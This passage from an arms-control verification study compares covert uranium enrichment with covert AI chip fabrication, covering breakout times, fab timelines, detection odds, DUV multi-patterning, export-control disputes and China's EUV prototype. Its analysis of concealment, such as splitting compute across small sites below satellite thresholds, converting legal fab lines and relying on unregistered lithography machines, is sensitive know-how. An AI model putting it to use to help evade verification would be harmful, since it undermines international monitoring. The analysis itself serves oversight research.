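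The first suspicion, if it dates from 2006, came about five years before enrichment began. High confidence came nearly three years before, and the public announcement came 27 months before. But exposure probably changed Iran's schedule. According to the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the plant could not start before 2010. According to the Q&A, it could then make about one weapon's worth of HEU a year. On that schedule, the announcement came at least three months before the plant could have started and about 15 months before it could have made enough HEU for a weapon.

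Governments then took until November 2013 to agree interim limits on Fordow with Iran, and until 2015 to agree a full deal. Exposure ended Fordow's value as a secret plant, and inspectors were watching when it started operating. But a monitor who expects a find to stop a project has to allow time for confirmation and diplomacy.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon after deciding to do so. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it depends on the programme's enrichment capacity and on how much uranium it feeds in and how enriched that uranium already is. For a plant running at a constant rate:

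$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{separative work still needed}}{\text{separative work per year}}$$

The reference plant does 5,360 SWU a year, so the material it starts with makes an enormous difference.

| Starting material | Work still needed | Time at the reference plant |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 SWU | 12 months |
| 5% enriched | about 1,560 SWU | 3½ months |
| 19.75% enriched | 520 SWU | 5 weeks |
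| 60% enriched | about 140 SWU | 10 days |

These times don't include the days or weeks an operator might need to prepare the cascades, or the time it would then take to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon.

By May 2025 Iran held enough material from the bottom row for about nine bombs, according to figures in an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). By then Fordow could also enrich uranium much faster than the reference plant. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) calculated that Fordow could have turned the smaller stock Iran held that February into enough weapons-grade uranium for seven weapons in three weeks.

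Even a declared plant is hard to monitor at such speeds. The IAEA warned in December 2024 that it could not guarantee timely detection of enrichment beyond 60% without more frequent and intensive checks, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024).

The best-known official estimates provide little information about hidden plants. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at a year under the 2015 deal, and by March 2022 they had lowered their estimate to as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought it more likely to use covert ones.

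A stock of enriched uranium also removes a second chance to detect a hidden plant, when the state obtains uranium hexafluoride to feed it. After Fordow was exposed, the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that Iran would have had to divert the gas from a conversion plant monitored by the IAEA, build a secret conversion plant, or buy the gas illicitly. A state that already has 60% enriched hexafluoride outside inspectors' control can skip that step. It could start a small hidden plant and have enough for a weapon within weeks, so a monitor would have to find the plant before it ran.

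### From bare ground to a training run

No fab can produce a year's worth of chips in ten days. The three schedules here are from TSMC's first fab in Arizona, its Fab 18 in Tainan and the small Rapidus line in Hokkaido, in months from the start of construction.

| Stage | TSMC Arizona, first fab | TSMC Fab 18, first phase | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | April 2021 | January 2018 | September 2023 |
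| First major tools arrive | month 20 | about month 13 | month 15 |
| First test wafers or transistors | month 36 | – | month 22 |
| Volume production | months 42–44 | about month 27 | planned for 2027, month 40 or later |

In Arizona, builders finished raising the steel frame in mid-2022, and the first tools arrived that December. In 2023, TSMC said it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it postponed production by about a year. The first test wafers started in April 2024. Engineers used them to qualify the process, which means showing that every step works reliably enough to make chips for customers. Volume production followed in the last quarter of 2024.

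TSMC did not announce the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors until October 2025, month 54. Even then, the wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

Fab 18 reached volume production about 16 months faster than Arizona, even though its process was new and Arizona's was already running in Taiwan. At Fab 18, TSMC had thousands of experienced staff and most of its suppliers nearby. A covert builder with a similar workforce might match Fab 18's pace, but one without such a workforce would probably take longer than Arizona did. Rapidus made working test transistors faster than Arizona made test wafers, but it licensed its process from IBM and ASML helped it openly.

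The shell is the easiest stage to shorten, because a state can put the line in an existing building. Using one that already has a cleanroom might save a year. Experienced installers can save months on installing the tools, and engineers who already have a proven recipe can save much more on qualification.

Other delays are harder to avoid. A wafer spends about three months in a commercial fab, some of it waiting for busy machines. A small line with idle tools might cut this to two months, but each wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps in order.

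This also limits how quickly engineers can raise the yield. They have to wait for finished chips to see the full effect of a change, so a team gets four to six complete rounds a year. It can run experiments side by side and test single steps in days, but some faults appear only in finished chips. Suppose the reference fab starts 265 wafers a month and its yield is 20% for the first six months and 50% after that. It would need almost 16 months of wafer starts to make 100,000 working chips, compared with 12 months at a steady 50%.

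Packaging and testing might then take two months, and installing the last chips in servers another month. At the rate used earlier for the reference fab's output, a training run on 1,000 chips would then take nine days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strictest proposed limit. A run on all 100,000 would take about three months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, the loosest. A state could probably keep back 1,000 existing chips, so a secret fab matters more for reaching the looser limits.

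### The two sites on one calendar

The table puts the reference plant and reference fab on the same scale. It assumes the plant takes 24 months to build, a little longer than North Korea said Yongbyon took, and the fab follows Fab 18's schedule with a steady yield of 50%. It also assumes detection happens when equipment is installed, because that was roughly when American agencies became confident about Fordow.

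| | Plant, natural uranium | Plant, 60% stock | Fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest likely detection | month 18 | month 18 | month 13 |
| First output | month 24 | month 24 | month 32, first packaged chips |
| Amount that matters | month 36 | month 24, plus 10 days | month 44 |
| Warning time | 18 months | about 6 months | 31 months |
| Warning time if found six months after production starts | 6 months | about −6 months | 11 months |

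Finding the fab at either point would give much more warning than finding an enrichment plant, mainly because many slow stages lie between the arrival of the tools and the hundred-thousandth chip. If a monitor noticed that an EUV machine was missing before anyone installed it, the warning would be even longer. If the builder kept to Arizona's schedule, the warning would be about 40 months.

But the fab's figures are based on spreading production over a full year, and its machines could probably work much faster. At 1,060 wafer starts a month, four times the assumed rate, the EUV machine would still be in use for less than a fifth of its available time. If the other tools and the memory supply could keep up, the fab would have its 100,000 chips by month 35. Warning time would fall from 31 months to 22, or from 11 months to two if the find came after production had started. A line already equipped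 inside a legal electronics plant would give even less warning, because it could skip most of the stages before qualification.

All these figures describe what happens if somebody finds the site.

### What repeated looks add

A project that takes longer gives a monitor more chances to find it. If each look has a probability p of finding the site, the chance of at least one success in n looks is:

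$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a monitor looks for a hidden site once every three months, each look has a 10% chance of finding it, and governments need six months to respond. If an enrichment plant starts with a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, only the six looks up to month 18 come early enough, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. If it starts with natural uranium, there is time for ten looks, and the chance is 65%. For a fab, there is time for 12 looks, and the chance is 72%. A fab also needs more power and parts than an enrichment plant, so each look should be more likely to find it. At 20% per look, the chance of finding the fab in time would be 93%.

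The formula holds only if the looks are independent, and they seldom are. An analyst who mistook a fab for a warehouse in March will probably do so again in June, working from a similar picture and the same idea of what a fab looks like. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor's methods cannot recognise the site at all, and a 50% chance that each look has a 20% chance of success. The first look still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of a find within 12 looks is only 47%, compared with 72% under independence, and further looks can never raise it above 50%.

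More satellite images would therefore help less than a second method with different blind spots. If satellite images and purchase records each independently had a 47% chance of exposing the fab, the combined chance would be 72%. Analysts could also learn where to look from a defector or a missing machine, which would make later images more useful. American agencies decided that another secret plant was Iran's obvious option, then searched for several years before finding Fordow.

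The chance per look also changes over time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between states' ability to hide nuclear work and other governments' ability to detect it. In their model, new technology improves concealment smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The scores they give each side are illustrative, so the model can't give a value for p, but it is still a good reason not to use one fixed value for a fab that might operate for ten years.

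Baker finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, yet every associated weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Warning time for whole programmes was therefore positive, but discovery didn't stop North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006.

### After a late find

If a monitor finds an enrichment plant too late, closing it does not remove the HEU already made. The material remains usable indefinitely, fits in a small room and needs no power. Building a weapon from it takes more time, but Allison and Herzog note that this work can be done in small laboratories and is difficult to observe, so the monitor may get no second warning.

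Iran shows how hard it is to recover enriched uranium even when the plants are known. The IAEA (2025) says it stopped field inspections when the attacks began in June 2025, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement. That October, its director general estimated that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was buried at the bombed sites, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank hostile to Iran's government.

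More than a year later, nobody had checked the stock. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran had not told the agency what happened to it, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, had also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls the status of Iran's programme unclear.

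The agency had also lost track of a whole enrichment plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. No public evidence shows that the plant has ever run. But if it had the same enrichment capacity as the reference plant and held the missing stock, it could have made its first significant quantity in the time between two board meetings.

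Satellite images can't fill the gap. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that images from July 2026 showed little movement at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan but continuing work at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that the IAEA has not been allowed to visit. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Analysts have had plenty of time to watch the mountain, but they can't see what is inside.

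If a fab is found late, closing it stops the supply of new chips but leaves the ones already made. Those chips lose most of their value within a few years, and they have to run to be useful in the meantime. Running 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 MW, ten times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre.

The owner could divide the 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each, all below that level. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. But the sites would probably share suppliers, staff and network links, so their chances of discovery would not be independent either. The monitor might miss all 20, or find one and follow the links to the rest.

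A finished training run would remove much of this advantage. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy on to a few drives and keep after the chips are gone, though better models may soon make it obsolete. A monitor trying to prevent a particular model would have to act before training ends, which for the largest run would be three or four months after the last chips were ready. Training needs a lot of electricity, unlike the final work on a bomb, so a monitor who had missed the fab would still have a reasonable chance of finding the computers.

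## Repeat the judgement for older chip processes

A fab without EUV wouldn't need the machine that a monitor can track most easily. SMIC already makes AI chips with DUV machines alone. But older processes make slower chips that use more electricity for the same work, so a state would need to make many more of them to match the reference fab's 100,000 H100-equivalents a year.

### How DUV machines print finer patterns

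The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a standard formula:

$$\text{feature size} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, gives a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35 for DUV immersion machines. With k₁ at 0.25, a line and the gap beside it are each about 36 nm wide, so one exposure can't repeat lines more closely than every 71 nm. TSMC's 7 nm process repeats its closest wires every 40 nm.

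Multi-patterning gets around the limit by building one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, then prints the lines between them. In another, machines coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two thinner lines. Repeating the process gives four. STEEL Team and colleagues found signs of doubling and quadrupling in N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, while TSMC's comparable 6 nm generation needed only doubling.

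Every extra pass adds work and another chance of error. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, about a dozen of its layers need two to four times as many exposures. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, who wrote the report, estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each pass also has to line up with earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip.

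Production also takes longer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC. Multi-patterning probably explains only part of the difference, since the eight months also include packaging.

These drawbacks would deter a company more than a government. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's planned 5 nm process would cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. The extra cost is much smaller at 14 nm. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the cost of lithography would add only about 19% to the cost of a wafer.

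### What Chinese chipmakers had achieved by late 2026

SMIC's N+3 process matches TSMC's 6 nm generation in density, but TechInsights found that it falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes. STEEL Team and colleagues think a further DUV process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm generation, but they expect it to take longer and cost more than the last step did.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI processors had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Together with the 20% estimate for 5 nm, this suggests a working range of 20% to 40% for large chips, although yields may have risen since then.

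Huawei's shipments are a poor guide to what SMIC could make before 2026. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But most of these processors used dies made by TSMC, of which Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by about mid-2026.

The targets for 2026 depend much more on Chinese production. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range, according to people quoted by Bloomberg and cited in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips (Tom's Hardware). Based on published figures, a 910C performs roughly four-fifths as many operations per second as an H100. If Huawei met its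 target, the 910Cs alone would equal about 470,000 H100s, almost five years of the reference fab's output.

That is still a small amount by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, even with smuggled and stockpiled HBM. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

Analysts disagree about whether memory or wafers are the tighter limit. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. In July 2026, however, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described the shortage of 7 nm-class capacity as an immediate constraint. Both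 could be right, because Huawei has priority on SMIC's lines and its rivals compete for the remaining capacity.

Fedasiuk and Torres give a much higher figure, calculating that the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafer starts. This is an upper limit because it considers only lithography and assumes the machines run at their rated speed all year. SemiAnalysis' figure of 720,000 a year for SMIC is a better guide to what a complete production line can do. SMIC's output may not represent the whole country's for long, because SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm-class processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

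### The penalty in wafers and electricity

Nvidia has made AI chips of almost the same size on three generations of process, which allows a rough comparison of the processes. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second (teraflops) in a format commonly used for training, and draws 700 W. The A100, made on a 7 nm process, reaches 312 teraflops at 400 W. The V100 reaches 125 teraflops at 300 W. TSMC made the V100 on a 12 nm process, a refinement of its 16 nm generation, so it can stand in for a 14 nm chip.

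Nvidia designed its 28 nm chips before it added circuits for AI, so a fair comparison needs a hypothetical chip. TSMC said its 16 nm process fitted about twice as many transistors into the same area as its 28 nm process and ran about 65% faster at the same power. Without those two gains, the V100 would deliver about 38 teraflops and draw 150 W.

To match the reference fab's annual output, a state would need:

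$$\text{chips} = 100{,}000 \times \frac{989}{\text{teraflops per chip}}$$

The table assumes 63 candidate dies per wafer and a 50% yield at every node. Data centre power includes servers and cooling, at the same ratio as the 1 kW per H100 used earlier.

| Process | Chips a year | Wafers a year | Wafer starts a month | Data centre power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm class, with EUV | 100,000 | 3,200 | 265 | 100 MW |
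| 7 nm | 317,000 | 10,100 | 840 | 180 MW |
| 14 nm | 791,000 | 25,100 | 2,100 | 340 MW |
| 28 nm | 2.6 million | 83,000 | 6,900 | 560 MW |

At a 20% yield, the 7 nm fab would need 2,100 wafer starts a month instead of 840.

Some of the difference between Nvidia's chips comes from better design rather than the process, so the penalty at 7 nm may be much smaller than the table suggests. According to figures the Chinese company Biren published in 2022, its processor with two 7 nm dies was slightly faster than the H100 and drew 550 W. Biren designed it for TSMC's process, and a version made by SMIC might do worse. But a good designer could probably avoid much of the extra power demand at 7 nm.

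At 28 nm the penalty could be much larger. Nvidia's M40, a real 28 nm chip from 2015, performs about 7 teraflops at 250 W. Matching the reference fab would take about 14 million of them, which would draw 3.5 GW before cooling.

The difficulty of hiding shifts most clearly from the fab to the data centres at 14 nm. The fab needs no EUV machine and far less multi-patterning than at 7 nm, and its 2,100 wafer starts a month are still few for a commercial plant. But its chips need more than three times as much power as the reference fab's. At 5 MW per site, they would fill 68 data centres instead of 20. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 64% to 97%.

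A 28 nm fab would be even more ordinary, but it would no longer be small. It would start about a third as many wafers as TSMC first planned for Arizona, and its chips would fill 112 of those data centres. A state trying to match the reference fab's full output would therefore gain little by using a process older than 14 nm.

Smaller goals would be easier to hide. Matching a thousand H100s, enough to pass the strictest proposed training limit in nine days, would take about 7,900 chips at 14 nm. Those chips would come from only 250 wafers and draw 3.4 MW. The same computing power at 28 nm would draw about 5.6 MW, still well below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. If the training limit were very low, the monitor would therefore have little chance of finding either the fab or the computers from above.

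### DUV machines are harder to account for

Immersion machines, like EUV machines, come mainly from ASML. Fedasiuk and Torres credit it with 90% of shipments, but Nikon also makes them. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. Its past sales suggest that more than a thousand are in use worldwide, including several hundred in China.

A hidden fab would need very few immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres rate the type that China mostly buys at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine running for three-quarters of the year could make 1.8 million exposures. The 7 nm fab in the table would need about 800,000 a year, even if it used an immersion machine for all 80 lithography steps. One machine would therefore be enough, and a register that was 99% accurate could miss ten of them.

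Still older machines could also matter. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2023 that DUV machines without immersion could print the line spacing of a 7 nm process with enough multi-patterning, and that machines using 248 nm light could do the same for 14 nm. Canon also makes some of these older machines. The calculation doesn't establish that they could align the passes accurately enough to give a useful yield. A monitor should still register them, but less urgently than immersion machines.

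DUV machines can last up to 30 years, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Each resale could introduce errors into the records. Reconstructing the history of every DUV machine would be much more work than tracing 340 EUV machines, and some of the early buyers no longer exist.

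Even an accurate location doesn't show what a machine is making. Ball (2025) told a US House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that the Netherlands allows some sales of machines to Chinese companies for making older chips, and that the buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced lines. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC could reach well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm just by reassigning machines it already had.

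### An ordinary building

Removing EUV would not greatly reduce the line's need for power and clean space. A small 7 nm or 14 nm line would use about a megawatt less and would not need a continuous hydrogen supply, but it would still need most of the 6 to 14 MW estimated for the reference fab. Satellite analysts could see the building as easily as the reference fab, but it would resemble any of hundreds of legal fabs.

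A state with a declared fab wouldn't need a new building. The 7 nm line's 840 wafer starts a month would be 1.4% of SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. At a 20% yield, the line would need 3.5%. Satellites and sales records would show nothing unusual, so the monitor would have to rely on inspections inside the fab.

Converting an existing line also reduces warning time. The 31 months of warning calculated earlier depended on noticing new tools arrive, but a converted fab's tools may have arrived legally ten years before. SMIC's long production time would restore about five months of warning if a monitor learned of the conversion at the start, but there might be no delivery or construction work to reveal it.

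### Where memory and packaging still help

At 7 nm, HBM remains a good point of control. An A100 with 80 GB of memory uses five working stacks, so 317,000 of them would need about 1.6 million stacks, three times as many as the reference fab would need. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up with the three main suppliers, but Ball says their HBM also depends on ASML's immersion machines, so one register of those machines could cover both logic and memory production.

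This control weakens as the chips get slower. An H100 moves about 3.4 GB a second to and from memory for each teraflop of computing speed. To keep the same ratio, an A100-class chip would need roughly 1,060 GB/s, a V100-class chip 420 GB/s and the 28 nm chip 130 GB/s. Ordinary graphics cards reach about 1,000 GB/s without HBM. A 14 nm or 28 nm chip could therefore use common graphics memory, and would then not need the most advanced packaging either.

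Graphics memory usually holds less data per chip than HBM, so an owner who used it instead would have to split a large model across more processors and move more data between them. Linking 791,000 chips would take a great deal of networking equipment, so a monitor concerned about 14 nm chips might learn more from large orders for switches and optical links than from HBM sales.

### The dispute over sales and servicing

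American advocates of tighter controls and European governments spent much of 2026 arguing about the DUV machines in China. The Netherlands had required licences for its advanced immersion machines since 2023, but it didn't extend the controls to more immersion machines and to measurement and inspection tools until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres say the delay gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. Chinese companies accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, according to CNAS.

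Fedasiuk and Torres propose regulating a machine by what it can do, such as how accurately it aligns layers, regardless of what the buyer says it is for. They would also have officials presume against exporting advanced lithography machines to anyone in China, because current rules let many Chinese companies buy them. Finally, they would stop ASML from servicing the capable machines already there. CNAS makes a similar case and says the United States could impose the rules on foreign companies if allies refused to agree to them.

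The MATCH Act would write much of this into law. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the act's chances improved after a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, and that the White House would still have some discretion over enforcement. By 5 December, members of Congress were trying to attach the act to the annual defence bill and pass it before the year-end recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

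IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, and 葉 cites a JP Morgan estimate that the company's 2028 revenue could be 10% lower. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that a ban would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster, according to Stanciuc. CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and would continue either way. That answers the claim about China's intentions, but Chinese toolmakers might still improve faster if local fabs had to buy from them.

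Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, warned of disruption to chip supply chains. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections. Reiners also expects that China would retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines.

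The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called European controls effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He and Ball could both be right, because Ball complained that buyers diverted machines after a legal sale. An exporter can follow every licence condition and still not know which chips the buyer is making with its machines five years later.

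The dispute over servicing matters most to a monitor. CNAS cites one manufacturing expert's estimate that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and expects China's fleet to deteriorate significantly within a year without it. If so, a ban on servicing would hurt large commercial fabs but do less to stop a small hidden one, which could keep a single machine running with parts from several others.

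A ban would also end the visits that let ASML's engineers see where the machines are and whether anyone has moved them. Under a verification agreement, it might be better to allow servicing only if each machine is at its registered site and ASML reports every visit to the monitor. An owner who hid a machine would then lose the maintenance that keeps it accurate.

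## Repeat the judgement for a state that builds its own tools

A state that builds its own lithography machines doesn't need ASML's engineers, and its machines would never appear in ASML's sales records. China is the only state known to be building its own complete EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype. The project is therefore the best available test of whether a state can hide a large chipmaking effort.

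### The Shenzhen prototype

The team finished the machine in a high-security laboratory in early 2025, according to Potkin's Reuters investigation, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. The engineers had tried and failed to make it as small as ASML's machines, so they built a much larger one to get more power. By December it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

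Potkin's sources thought that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the knowledge of former ASML employees. China had begun recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit from ASML was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with a generous signing bonus, and then recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases.

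The team also needed foreign parts, so it salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. The prototype reportedly also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV machines, with a camera filming each desk. Any EUV parts the project has might explain some of what American officials suspected in 2026, even if no complete ASML machine reached China.

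Optics are the prototype's main weakness. No lens transmits EUV light, so the machine must use mirrors, and even the best reflect only about 70% of it. After 11 reflections, a typical number between the source and the wafer, about 2% of the light is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left. Small flaws in every mirror can therefore more than halve the light that reaches the wafer. Zeiss, ASML's supplier, takes months to produce each mirror.

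Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the thousands of engineers involved, did not respond to Reuters. According to Asia Times, a commentary in the Communist Party-aligned newspaper Global Times dismissed the report as a sign of Western unease but did not dispute that the prototype existed. ASML replied that wanting to copy its technology made sense but doing so was "no small feat".

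Nearly everything known publicly about the machine comes from Reuters' anonymous sources. In September 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said openly that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026). His statement supports Reuters' general account but not the details about Shenzhen.

### What stayed secret, and for how long

The prototype came from a government initiative that had run for six years. In April 2025, when the prototype was already complete, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Either ASML did not know about the prototype, or it thought a machine that only produced light changed little.

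Some hints had reached the public. In March 2025 TechPowerUp described a Huawei EUV machine, but it also wrote that SMIC was helping to integrate such machines into its production. Reuters later found nothing nearly that advanced. That September, according to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported that SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with ties to Huawei, had an early-stage EUV project code-named "Mount Everest". Nobody outside seems to know how that project relates to the prototype.

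An analyst had good reason to discount such hints, because true reports were hard to tell from false ones. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that rumours of Chinese lithography advances had circulated for years and that claims of a 5 nm capability had proved false.

The case is also evidence that such a project is hard to keep secret indefinitely. Reuters reported on the project at least two years before the official date for a working chip, and more than four years before the date insiders thought likely. The story came from people who knew the project, as did the crucial information about Natanz and Tarmiya. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone found the laboratory from satellite images or electricity use.

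The public record doesn't show when any intelligence service learned of the prototype. American agencies knew about Fordow for years before their government announced it, so some may have known about Shenzhen long before December 2025. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting employees of Western technology companies, but it was describing a general pattern. One China watcher, quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), called the case a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, but they may not have missed it. A monitor without access to secret intelligence should plan on finding out only when the information becomes public.

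### How far the prototype is from mattering

Estimates of China's progress differ by a decade or more, partly because they describe different milestones.

| Who | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2028 | working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project | 2030 | working chips from the prototype |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | by 2030 | China's own advanced lithography tools |
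| Low and colleagues | 2037–2039 | EUV machines in large-scale commercial production |
| Fouquet, November 2026 | 10–15 years behind | China's advanced chipmaking as a whole |

Huang's estimate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*, and Fouquet's from 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) used ASML's history as a guide and added 12 to 14 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype. They think China could go faster because it knows which approaches failed for ASML and has far more state money. AI may also speed up software and simulation, though much of the work still depends on physical experiments. Weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers could slow China down. They note that ASML's chief executive also put China 10 to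 15 years behind in 2024, so that estimate did not change after the prototype became public.

There was no sign of a working chip by late 2026. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had made no chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produced 15 W and that, by the company's count, 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Two Korean professors told Jo that such announcements may be meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

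Most of these experts are judging whether a machine could compete commercially, but a monitor needs to know when a machine could do the reference fab's EUV exposures. The fab needs only 28,000 to 74,000 a year, or three to eight an hour around the clock. ASML's NXE:3600D exposes 160 wafers an hour with a source of roughly 250 to 350 W. If speed fell in proportion to power, a machine with a 15 W source would expose seven to ten wafers an hour. Running half the time, it would make about 30,000 to 45,000 exposures a year, roughly what the reference fab needs at yields of 50% to 80%.

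The calculation shows that a machine's light source can be useless to a commercial chipmaker and still be powerful enough for a hidden fab. It doesn't show that China could build such a machine now. It assumes mirrors as good as Zeiss's, accurate alignment between layers and a source that runs for months, and nobody has shown that a Chinese machine has any of these.

ASML's history suggests how wide that gap could be. In February 2015 the company reported that TSMC had exposed more than 1,000 wafers in a day on a pre-production EUV machine. At that pace, the machine could do a year of the reference fab's exposures in four to eleven weeks. The first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. One day's output doesn't prove that the machine could have made AI chips at a useful yield, but a monitor who waited for commercial success could be several years late. If the forecast by Low and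 colleagues is right, the time to worry would be the early or mid-2030s.

### Chinese DUV machines

Domestic DUV machines are much closer to use. In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that the machine can make 28 nm chips, that multi-patterning might extend it to 7 nm, and that most of its parts are Chinese.

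Reports in 2026 disagreed about how many of these machines existed. On 29 July The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and an older toolmaker, SMEE. It was expected to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. By September the Financial Times was reporting a target of 12 for the year and naming Yuliangsheng as the maker, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

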